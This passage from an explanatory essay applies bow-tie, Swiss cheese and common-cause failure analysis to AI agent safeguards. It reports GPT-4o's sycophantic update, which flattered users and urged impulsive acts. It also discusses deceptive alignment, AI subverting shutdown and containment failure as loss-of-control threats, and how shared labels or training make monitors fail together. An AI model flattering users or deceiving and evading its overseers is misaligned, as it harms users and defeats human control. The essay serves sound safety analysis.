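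Training, audits and maintenance programmes support barriers but are not barriers themselves. CCPS and EI give the example of an operator controlling a chemical reaction, whose competence can't prevent a loss of control by itself but helps the barrier that the operator is part of. Training for the company's reviewers likewise belongs underneath the approval barrier in the diagram, as does a test of the screening model before release. Under these rules, a threat line typically has one to five barriers.

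### The consequences in numbers

If the backup fails in 5% of the cases where the company needs it, the three deletions a year lead to:

3 × 0.05 = 0.15 permanent losses a year

That is one every six or seven years, or about a 53% chance of at least one within five years. In the other 2.85 cases a year, the company has an outage but recovers its data.

If the company halves the backup's failure rate, permanent losses fall to 0.075 a year, but there are still three outages. If it instead halves the share of wrong commands that the reviewer approves, permanent losses fall by the same amount and outages also fall, to 1.5 a year. A manager who cares only about permanent losses can choose the cheaper improvement, which will often be the backup, but one who is also responsible for outages has a reason to spend more on the review.

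These figures are no more precise than the fault tree behind them. Its range of roughly 0.5 to 20 deletions a year becomes 0.025 to 1 permanent losses a year, even if the backup's 5% failure rate is exact. That rate is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the backup fails less than 5% of the time, the company would need 59 test restores in a row without a failure, which would take more than a year at one a week.

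### Degradation factors and owners

A barrier that passes all three tests can still get worse, like the untested cut-off on the tank's filling pump. The company's safeguards can decay in similar ways:

- An engineer widens the access rule for a data migration and forgets to narrow it again. An expiry date on temporary permissions would counter this.
- The reviewer receives 200 requests a day and stops reading them. The company could cap the number or send fewer harmless commands for review.
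- The agent changes its plan after the reviewer has approved it. Software could refuse to run any plan that differs from the approved one.

CCPS and EI call these countermeasures degradation controls and don't require them to pass the full barrier tests. The handbook advises using degradation factors sparingly, because a diagram that shows every conceivable weakness is hard to read.

Each barrier then gets an owner who tracks its condition. At the company, the head of the platform team might own the access rule, the operations manager the approvals and a database engineer the backup. Listing "the AI team" as an owner would be a poor choice, because no one person would be responsible for noticing that the backups had stopped.

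CCPS and EI suggest recording a barrier's condition with simple colours: green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective, white for no data and black for switched off. They discourage numerical scores, which take a lot of time and can be gamed. AI teams will probably need white most. If a supplier replaces the model behind the output filter, earlier test results describe a different filter, so the barrier should be marked white until someone tests it again.

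The colours are there to prompt decisions, because colouring a barrier black doesn't itself reduce the risk. CCPS and EI want people to meet regularly to review whether the threats have changed, what condition the barriers are in, whether it is safe to continue, whether the operation needs temporary barriers, and in what order to make lasting repairs. Suppose the company's only reviewer goes on leave for a month and the software lets every permitted command through. According to the fault tree, deletions would then occur at a rate of 15 a year and permanent losses at 0.75 a year. The people at the meeting could pause the agent, find a substitute reviewer, or remove the agent's delete permission until the reviewer is back.

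### Bow ties by developers of AI agents

The most detailed evidence on how AI developers fill in bow ties comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews of about an hour each with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built agents for users outside the development team, in areas such as customer support and IT. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and placed it in the centre of a diagram. They then added causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls (which correspond to recovery barriers).

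The controls covered a wide range. The table shows how many developers described each of the main kinds:

| Control | Developers (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, responses or formats | 15 | The agent follows a predefined workflow |
| Checks on the agent's work | 14 | A second agent checks that an explanation matches the recommended steps |
| Ordinary software engineering | 14 | Backups, monitoring and code review |
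| Filtering of data going in and out | 11 | Dummy data replaces personal details |
| Access control | 9 | Confidential sales data never goes to a web search |
| Limits on tools and their effects | 8 | The team designs actions so that users can undo them |
| Human confirmation or revision | 7 | The agent asks before it deletes a policy |
| Timeouts | 3 | The agent stops after too many attempts |

Many of these barriers make an agent safer by limiting its autonomy, and Lee and colleagues regard this conflict as the central tension in the field. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance. A company that buys an agent because it can work independently may soon remove such limits.

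Thirteen of the developers also said that mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves ran on language models. One said of such a control that "you are introducing another point of failure". That is a good reason to doubt a barrier's independence, but not to remove it. The database company's human reviewer approves a fifth of the wrong commands and is still worth having, because the company has measured how often the reviewer fails. Few of the developers seem to have measured how often their own controls fail.

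Fifteen developers also said they had limited ownership of some risks, for instance because another team had built the component. One team depended on a tool with a security weakness that its makers did not treat as a priority, and had to work around it. Naming an owner on the diagram would at least have shown who was responsible, though it would not have changed the priorities of the tool's makers.

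The study covers a single company, and Lee and colleagues recruited only people who already had experience of dealing with these risks, so other developers may have fewer controls. The counts show what people mentioned in an interview about one chosen risk, so three mentions of timeouts don't mean that only three products have them. Nobody tested whether the controls worked.

### Bow ties for losing control of an advanced AI

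*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a bow tie for a much larger event, the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent, in a table of risk analysis techniques. The threats include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting what happens inside a model. The barriers on the right are international shutdown protocols, human oversight and a prepared incident response.

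The illustration is short, but it shows how hard the barrier tests are to pass at this scale. Red teaming and interpretability tools can detect a problem, but they don't stop it until somebody decides to act on the finding and is able to. A complete barrier might be a monitoring tool, a named person who has to respond within an hour, and a switch that cuts off the agent's computing power.

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint from June, goes further and puts numbers on such a bow tie. It gives a 12.8% probability that humans will lose control of an advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The method resembles the database calculation. Each of six threats has a starting probability, which the model multiplies by the failure probabilities of the barriers on its line. For deceptive alignment, the threat has a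 probability of 0.2. The three barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it and using better alignment techniques, and they fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45:

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The six lines add up to about 12.4% using the central values, and the simulation gives a slightly higher total because some of the ranges are lopsided.

All 23 inputs on this side of the diagram, six threats and 17 barrier entries, are judgments. The preprint describes them as expert-derived, but its appendix shows that many are the preprint's own inferences from sources that don't give the number. For example, it assumes that containing an AI in a restricted environment fails 60% of the time. This figure is based partly on role-playing games in which a person tries to talk a human guard into letting them out, and according to the appendix, no direct quote supports the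 range. A guess may be all that anyone can offer here, but it is weaker evidence than an estimate from experts asked about that specific barrier.

The preprint tests how much its guessed inputs matter by changing one group at a time. With all six threat probabilities at the bottom of their ranges, the result falls to 8.2%, and with all of them at the top it rises to 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the 90% interval. Changing the effectiveness of alignment techniques moves the result only between 11.5% and 14.1%. With every threat and barrier at the favourable end of its range, the same formula gives about 4%, and with all of them at the unfavourable end it gives about 30%.

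The published interval is narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so high values for some tend to cancel out low values for others. This would be reasonable if the errors were unrelated, but the inputs come from a few sources and a single interpretation of them, so if some are too optimistic, others probably are too. The range from 4% to 30% better reflects what the model implies, though it still depends on the list of threats being right.

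A more basic problem is that the preprint misdescribes its severity figure. The abstract presents 1.85, on a scale from 1 to 10, as the expected severity once humans have lost control, and concludes that the recovery barriers work in most scenarios. But the formula already multiplies by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences. The figure therefore doesn't show that the barriers work in most scenarios.

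Applying the barrier rules would also change the diagram. One of the six threats, an AI subverting its shutdown mechanisms, is a barrier failure rather than the start of a sequence. International governance appears as a barrier on two threat lines, but a treaty can't detect or stop a particular AI system without inspectors and some means of enforcement.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using bow ties for a similar problem, in which a developer loses control of AI agents inside its own company. They argue that bow ties trace harm to the failure of individual parts and need a clear triggering event, which may not exist if control slips away gradually. CCPS and EI would dispute the first point, as they consider the diagram neutral about causes. The second point is harder to answer, because a bow tie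 without a top event has no centre. An analyst can set a threshold, such as "nobody can reverse the agents' code changes within 24 hours", and draw the diagram around that. This works if the company can measure the threshold, but it reduces months of small changes to a few boxes on the left, and those changes may be what the company most needs to understand.

### What the diagram makes easy to see, and what it hides

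The main argument for a bow tie is that people who would never read a fault tree can use it. CCPS and EI say that everyone from operators to senior managers and members of the public can readily understand one, but they are promoting the method. The IBM interviews give the claim some support, since 35 developers each completed a bow tie within an hour that also included other tasks. That shows the format is quick to learn, but not that the diagrams were right. A company can test whether its own diagram is understood by asking the reviewer to find the approval barrier and explain what should happen if it turns red.

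Separate lines make the diagram readable but hide interactions. During a data migration, the database company's agent misreads more instructions, an engineer may have loosened the access rule, and the reviewer is busy. The bow tie shows these in three different places, with no line connecting them. Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, found a similar problem when they drew a bow tie for the gates that release water from a dam. The barriers looked independent until the team considered an attacker as well as accidents, and found that some of them shared a network that one person could compromise.

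Long lists of barriers create a different problem, because they look reassuring. CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow tie with 20 preventive and 32 recovery "barriers", and warn that such a diagram can convince managers that an accident is impossible. Most of the entries were probably important degradation controls that supported a few real barriers. An AI company could easily produce a similar list from its usage policy, staff training, model tests, ethics board and incident log, but none of these would stop a delete command already on its way to the server.

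## Tracing an incident through layers of defence

A company draws a bow tie diagram before anything goes wrong. Suppose the AI agent then deletes the software company's live customer database. The diagram lists the barriers that should have stopped the command, and an investigator has to find out why they didn't. The Swiss cheese model can guide that investigation, though many people who cite the model use only the picture.

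### From holes to earlier decisions

An investigator can apply the model in four steps:

1. List every layer that should have stopped the event, in the order in which the event reached them.
2. Describe the hole in each layer at the moment the event got through.
3. Separate the active failures from the latent conditions.
4. Ask which earlier decision made each hole, and look for evidence of that decision.

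Suppose two of the weaknesses on the company's bow tie let the command through. An engineer had widened the access rule two weeks earlier and never narrowed it again, and the reviewer approved the command without reading it. "Weak access control" and "human error" would be poor descriptions of these holes, because they would fit almost any incident. A better description of the second hole is "the reviewer approved 200 requests that day, at about nine seconds each", because the investigator can check it against the logs.

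Reason defines active failures as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, including slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules. Their effects are immediate and usually brief. The reviewer's approval was an active failure. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, senior managers and the people who write procedures. Some make errors more likely, for example when a company sends 200 requests a day to one reviewer. Others leave a lasting hole in a defence, for example when the software lets engineers widen permissions without an expiry date.

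The engineer's lapse is harder to classify because it happened in a moment but went unnoticed for two weeks. The label matters little as long as the analysis records both the lapse and the missing expiry date.

A decision can create a latent condition without being a mistake. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, this is why Reason, on John Wreathall's advice, stopped using his original term, "latent errors". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from American health care, where a machine learning model helped decide which patients should get extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and they could miss out on extra care even if doctors and nurses made no mistakes. The developers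 were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it.

Reason later allowed for accidents without any active failure. In 1993, after studying reports on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he revised his model to include a separate path directly from managers' decisions to the defences.

The fourth step matters most because, as Reason says, the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people. If the company dismisses its reviewer, the replacement will also face 200 requests a day. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes from a swamp, because dealing with them one by one doesn't prevent more while the conditions that produce them remain.

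Every decision depends on earlier ones, so the investigator also needs a rule for when to stop. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, notes that any injury has an infinite number of causes without which it would not have happened, including the worker's presence at work that day. He recommends concentrating on causes that somebody can control. At the company, the inquiry can stop at the operations manager who set the reviewer's workload, unless the manager asked for a second reviewer and the finance director refused.

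### The four levels of HFACS

Reason's picture doesn't tell an investigator what kinds of hole to look for. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two specialists in aviation accidents, filled that gap in 2000 with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the US Department of Transportation published. It sorts causes into four levels. Delbarre's *Le « SWISS CHEESE MODEL »*, training material from the International Civil Aviation Organization, presents the same four levels as part of Reason's model. With the deleted database as the example, they are:

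- **Unsafe acts:** the reviewer approves the command without reading it.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** the reviewer is tired and has 200 requests to get through.
- **Unsafe supervision:** the operations manager knows about the queue and does nothing.
- **Organisational influences:** senior managers reward teams for the number of tasks the agent completes.

The investigator usually starts with the unsafe act and works towards the organisation. Each level has narrower categories. Unsafe acts, for example, divide into errors and deliberate violations, a distinction that also appears in Reason's work. He separated slips and lapses, in which a person carries out a sound plan wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Different kinds of unsafe act need different remedies. A clearer screen might prevent a slip by the company's reviewer, but it wouldn't help if the reviewer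 had decided that reading the requests was a waste of time.

Fixed categories also let an organisation compare incidents. If the company investigates 20 near misses and finds an overloaded reviewer in 12 of them, it has a much better case for hiring a second reviewer than it would after a single deletion.

HFACS describes people, so it fits the test driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash more easily than it fits a model that misreads an instruction. If an analyst records the model's misreading as an unsafe act, preconditions such as fatigue make no sense. It is simpler to treat the misreading as the threat and use HFACS for the people who designed, supervised and approved the system.

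An investigator who sees four levels may also feel obliged to find a failure at each. This is especially tempting at the top level, because every organisation has faults. Kroll and colleagues list several they consider common in information technology, including constant rush, short-term financial thinking and cultures in which nobody may bring bad news. Their list is a good source of interview questions, but it is not evidence that any of these faults contributed to a particular incident.

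### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. That explains roughly what went wrong in training, but not why OpenAI's checks missed it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) goes through the checks before release. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account contains most of what a layer-by-layer analysis needs,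 although it never mentions Swiss cheese.

| Layer before release | What it showed | Why it did not stop the update | What OpenAI promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy | Add sycophancy tests and broaden the others |
| Spot checks: experienced staff talk to the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style | Give spot checks more weight in the final decision |
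| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reports no result for this update | The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users | Treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch |
| A/B test: a small share of users try the new model | These users seemed to like it | The metrics could not show sycophancy in enough detail | Improve the tests and sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase |
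| Launch decision | Good metrics on one side, the testers' doubts on the other | OpenAI trusted the metrics | Approve behaviour explicitly at each launch, and block on testers' doubts even if the A/B test looks good |

OpenAI also tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and has people deliberately attack the model. It runs the first check only on potentially frontier models, and the second only on those and risky new products. It doesn't say whether it ran either check on this update, and neither was designed to look for flattery.

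One more layer, recovery, came after release. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday and monitored the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The recovery worked, but some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people the model harmed.

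The clearest active failure is the decision to launch, which OpenAI itself said was wrong. Staff knew that some testers were uneasy but released the model anyway, and the effect was immediate. The decision-makers had good test results and satisfied users, with only a vague objection on the other side, so this was hardly an absent-minded slip.

The latent conditions are more instructive. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its launch process. It also had no test to enforce its rule against sycophancy, which was a decision, or at least an omission, that someone could have corrected months earlier.

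A second latent condition was that the launch rules gave model behaviour less weight than safety. Safety tests could block a release, but OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. A third was that, by its own account, OpenAI had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because it had seen less of that use a year earlier. This hole opened as people began to use ChatGPT differently while the checks stayed much the same.

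In HFACS terms, the launch decision is the unsafe act, and the misleadingly good results are its precondition. The missing test fits the supervision level because it concerns a known problem that nobody had corrected. The launch rules belong to the organisational level.

Neither account explains why the research on emotional reliance had not reached the launch process, who made the final decision, or whether the company was in a hurry. An outside investigator would also want to know whether testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates, as OpenAI had released five major ones since the previous May. Reason argues that an organisation can't find its recurrent error traps without analysing near misses in detail. An earlier update that felt slightly off but turned out fine would have been either a near miss or a false alarm that made the next warning easier to dismiss.

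The last column of the table lists promises that OpenAI published a week after the release, and they match the holes well. The promise to block a launch on a tester's doubt also resembles what Reason admired in air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers. These organisations stay preoccupied with the possibility of failure, and in an emergency they hand control to the experts on the spot. But such a rule will sometimes block a harmless change because experienced testers dislike it. We will learn whether OpenAI follows the rule only when testers again raise a vague objection to a popular update.

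### What the layers explain and what they leave out

The Swiss cheese model explains how a bad update could pass so many checks. Each check tested for something other than sycophancy, and the only people who noticed a problem couldn't say exactly what it was. An investigator who looked only at the training would have recommended better training, as OpenAI largely did in its first account. The second account led to changes in who can stop a launch and on what grounds, which should help with other problems too.

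The picture is less accurate about how the checks worked together. In Reason's drawing, each slice can stop the hazard by itself. OpenAI's test sets, spot checks and A/B test could only inform the launch decision, so in bow-tie terms they were detectors attached to a single barrier. Adding a sycophancy test might not have been enough, because under the rules in force that April, the people deciding could have set aside a bad score as they did the testers' doubts. OpenAI needed to change both the tests and the rules, but an analyst who draws five separate slices could easily conclude that changing either would be enough.

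The drawing also starts with a hazard that already exists, so it can't show where the sycophancy came from. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested such changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

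An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings. Two proposed changes would each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
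|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (neither change) | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.72 | 0.58 | Frank |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

Each change passes its own test, but the two together fail. An investigator who examined either change alone would find no hole in it, so only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

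Users' approval was also used twice, first to help train the model and then as a sign of quality in the A/B test, which counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on the test. The slices look separate in the drawing, so an investigator has to check whether two of them depend on the same thing.

### An argument for more safeguards

AI developers mostly use the Swiss cheese model to argue for having many safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) write that researchers used to look for a single way to make AI do what people intend, but many now favour defence in depth. This is the engineering practice of using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Wreathall had brought the idea from the nuclear industry to Reason's model. Google DeepMind cites defence in depth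 in its plans against the misuse of AI, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, has argued that his own field is best seen as one layer among several.

The argument for using several layers of defence is that no single layer is reliable enough. Dung and Mai quote the International AI Safety Report 2025, a review by a large group of experts, which concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dung and Mai illustrate the gain from combining layers with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases.

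That is a reasonable argument for building more layers, provided that somebody checks that they are independent. But developers and investigators use the model differently. A developer who shows the picture in a safety plan is making a forecast about holes that nobody has found yet, whereas an investigator has to name the holes, which may be embarrassing. This probably explains part of the difference, since a company can publish the forecast without admitting any fault. OpenAI's second account is useful because it is specific about what failed. A developer could provide the same detail in advance by listing the kind of failure that each layer would miss.

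### The dispute over Reason's model

Safety researchers have argued about the Swiss cheese model for more than twenty years. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) calls it the most popular model of accident causation and summarises the disagreement. Critics consider it sequential and oversimplified, while supporters think it embodies systems theory.

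Shappell and Wiegmann, among others, complained that Reason never defined the holes, and they developed HFACS to remedy this. Other critics warned that practitioners would have to interpret the slices and holes for themselves, and might end up with something of little practical use. Thomas Perneger's survey of health professionals who used the picture provides evidence for this, as only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

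Reason admitted in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model. In the report, written with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, he added that he had never meant the model as a scientific theory that could be tested that way. Larouzee and Le Coze, who quote the passage, think the model's vagueness is also a strength, because it lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss an accident using the same drawing.

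Both sides have a point, but Reason's concession matters for investigators. If the model fits every accident, finding holes in the layers after an incident doesn't confirm the analysis, because almost any set of checks looks full of holes once something has got through. A better test is whether closing the holes prevents similar incidents. For OpenAI, that would mean fewer surprises in later updates.

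A second group of critics objects that the Swiss cheese model is linear. Hollnagel, who was Reason's co-author in 2006, classed it in 2004 as a "complex linear" model because it adds up latent conditions and unsafe acts but doesn't represent how causes and effects influence each other. Wong and Pawlicki group it with Heinrich's dominoes as a chain-of-events model. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker fears that it leads people to improve each part separately and neglect the whole.

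Hopkins has the best answer to Nancy Leveson's comparison of the Swiss cheese model with dominoes. The first domino is enough to bring down the rest, whereas a hole in one slice doesn't make a hole in the next. Each failed barrier was necessary for the accident, and none was sufficient. Larouzee and Le Coze add that Leveson misread the model's drawing by taking the unsafe act, rather than the accident, as its final event.

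These replies show that the Swiss cheese model isn't a linear chain of events, but not that it can represent feedback. Larouzee and Le Coze call it systemic because of its breadth, while Hollnagel uses the word in a different sense. An accident model can include the chief executive and still be unable to represent a loop in which users' approval shaped an AI's training, the training shaped the AI, and the AI then won more approval.

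Both defences also question the critics' motives. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that scholars build reputations by challenging famous work, and that consultants profit from replacing a popular method with their own. They acknowledge that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm themselves, with clients such as British Airways. Hopkins, who wrote for a volume in Reason's honour, suggests that newcomers sometimes attack the leading figures to establish themselves. Some of this may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether the picture is linear.

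Reason himself raised the objection about blame, writing in 1997 that the emphasis might have shifted too far towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. In 2004, Mark Young and colleagues, who studied transport accidents, went further and warned of a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where ordinary human error had been the main cause. An investigator who has to trace every hole to a decision will usually trace it to a manager.

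Investigators use the Swiss cheese model to find causes rather than to assign blame. Reason argues that the important question after an accident is how and why the defences failed, and that decisions which created latent conditions may have been sensible. Dekker worries about hindsight bias, but Hopkins argues that it does most damage when people allocate blame, and that hindsight helps an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident. That goes a little too far, because hindsight can also make a vague warning look clear. OpenAI's testers seem prescient now, but their unease would look like an ordinary difference of taste if the update had gone well. An investigator can reduce this problem by recording what each person knew at the time, and by accepting that some accidents do come down to one person's error.

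The last criticism is that the model doesn't show how the layers affect each other or change over time. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, an article on Reason's legacy, describes the Swiss cheese picture as a static metaphor that can't capture the gradual erosion of safety. Reason apparently saw this limitation too, because he once drew a little mouse nibbling at one of the defences. Kroll and colleagues think safety science has moved beyond the model, which in their view assumes that failure is random. They treat safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts interact.

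The criticism that the model makes accidents look random applies more to the drawing than to Reason's text. He wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. Hopkins similarly argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing, not because of extraordinary bad luck. He concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, but he doesn't consider this a fault of the model. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on the drawing, which doesn't show whether the slices depend on each other.

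## Checking whether safeguards fail together

All three models are reassuring because they multiply small probabilities. The software company's fault tree multiplies the chance that the access rule permits a wrong command by the chance that the reviewer approves it. A quantitative bow tie does the same along each threat line, and the Swiss cheese model implies the same calculation without using numbers. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so that one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely.

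### The product rule and the beta factor

For two safeguards A and B, this rule always holds:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is B's ordinary failure probability. If each check misses 10% of wrong commands, 1% of wrong commands would then get past both. If B instead misses half of the commands that A has missed, 5% get past both.

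One reason for such a difference is a common cause, which defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers often represent common causes with the beta factor, β. For two safeguards, β is the share of each one's failures that come from a cause affecting both. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, uses the example of two disks that hold the same data. In past records, 8 of every 100 disk failures came from overheating that disabled both disks, so β is 0.08.

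For two similar safeguards that each fail with probability q, the probability that both fail is about:

βq + (1 − β)²q²

The βq term covers the common cause, and the rest covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

| β | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 10 | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.000081 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.0005 |

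Common causes matter most when the safeguards are reliable. A β of 0.08 makes a joint failure 1.6 times as likely for the weak pair and 81 times as likely for the strong pair. Dung and Mai give a figure of one in ten billion for the chance that ten techniques all fail together, which holds if each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent. If 8% of each technique's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten, they would fail together about once in 125 cases.

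Choosing a high β to be safe can lead to poor decisions. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures and so distort decisions. An AI company that assumes a β of 0.5 without evidence might go without a second check that was worth having.

### A live database labelled as a test copy

Suppose someone at the software company wrongly labels the live customer database as a test copy. The agent then gets an instruction to delete old test copies. It reads the label and issues the command, the access rule permits it because anyone may delete test copies, and the reviewer sees the label and approves. All three work as intended but rely on the same wrong label. The company doesn't back up test copies, so nobody can restore the data.

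With L for the wrong label, the fault tree becomes:

T = M·A·R + C·A·R + L

The other minimal cut sets need three events each, but L is enough by itself. If it causes a deletion in one task out of 100,000, its probability of 0.00001 per task looks negligible beside an access rule that fails one time in ten. Over a year's 100,000 tasks, the results are:

| Cause | Deletions a year | Permanent losses a year |
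|---|---|---|
| The agent's mistakes, as in the original tree | 3 | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 |
| The wrong label | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.15 |

Deletions rise by a third, while permanent losses become almost eight times as frequent. The best way to spend money also changes. Halving the share of wrong commands that the reviewer approves used to halve permanent losses, but now only reduces them from 1.15 to 1.075. Halving the number of wrong labels would reduce them to 0.65. If the company made a copy before every deletion, whatever the label, and that copy failed 5% of the time, permanent losses would fall to 0.2.

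The company's existing tests would not reveal the problem, because its engineers planted only commands that were wrong according to the information on the reviewer's screen. A reviewer who catches every one of those will still approve the deletion of a system wrongly labelled "test copy". The engineers would have to put a wrong label on a harmless system and see whether anyone notices. They can't rely on waiting for a real case, because even at an average of one deletion a year, the company has about a 14% chance of going two years without one.

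Once someone has identified a common cause, the analyst should draw it as a separate basic event and use β only for common causes nobody has identified. Including the known cause in both would count it twice.

### What two checks may share

Nuclear analysts look for common causes of failure by asking what similar components share, such as a design, an installer, a maintenance crew or a hot room. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and test software. The table applies that list to a second model that the database company might buy to screen the agent's commands.

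| What the two models may share | How it could make them fail together |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from the same public code and regard the same bad habit as normal |
| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model and misread the same phrases |
| Training procedure and vendor | The screening model favours answers written in its own style |
| Tools and context | Both read the same database label |
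| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns, and neither applies a fixed rule |
| Standard of correctness | Both compare the command with a written task that is itself wrong |

Buying the screening model from a different vendor would avoid a shared training procedure and perhaps a shared lineage. It would not change the label, and different vendors typically train on overlapping public data.

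### Testing a pair of safeguards

The most direct test is to give both safeguards the same wrong commands and count how many get past both. Suppose the company plants 200 wrong commands, of which the screening model misses 20 and the reviewer misses 40. If the safeguards failed independently, we would expect them to miss 20 × 40 / 200 = 4 of the same commands, but 12 commands get past both.

To judge whether that could be luck, the analyst can use a method from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). The method calculates how much the overlap would vary if each safeguard's misses fell at random among the 200 commands. Here the standard deviation is about 1.7, so an overlap of 12 is almost five standard deviations above the prediction, and luck is a poor explanation.

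The choice of test commands also matters. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the agent's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the screening model misses 10% of the wrong commands that engineers write but 30% of those that the agent produces, the ratio is 3, and a company that tested only with its engineers' commands would underestimate the miss rate for the agent's commands threefold. Ghanem advises calculating a separate ratio for each kind of fault and measuring again whenever either model changes. This advice is sensible, but the article reports no experiment that uses the measurement.

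Testing becomes impractical when the safeguards are very reliable. If two checks each miss one command in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same command about once in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the company would need to plant about three million commands without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

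### Independently written programs

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the finished programs decides each answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests.

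Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests, comparing 241 outputs each time with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same test about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

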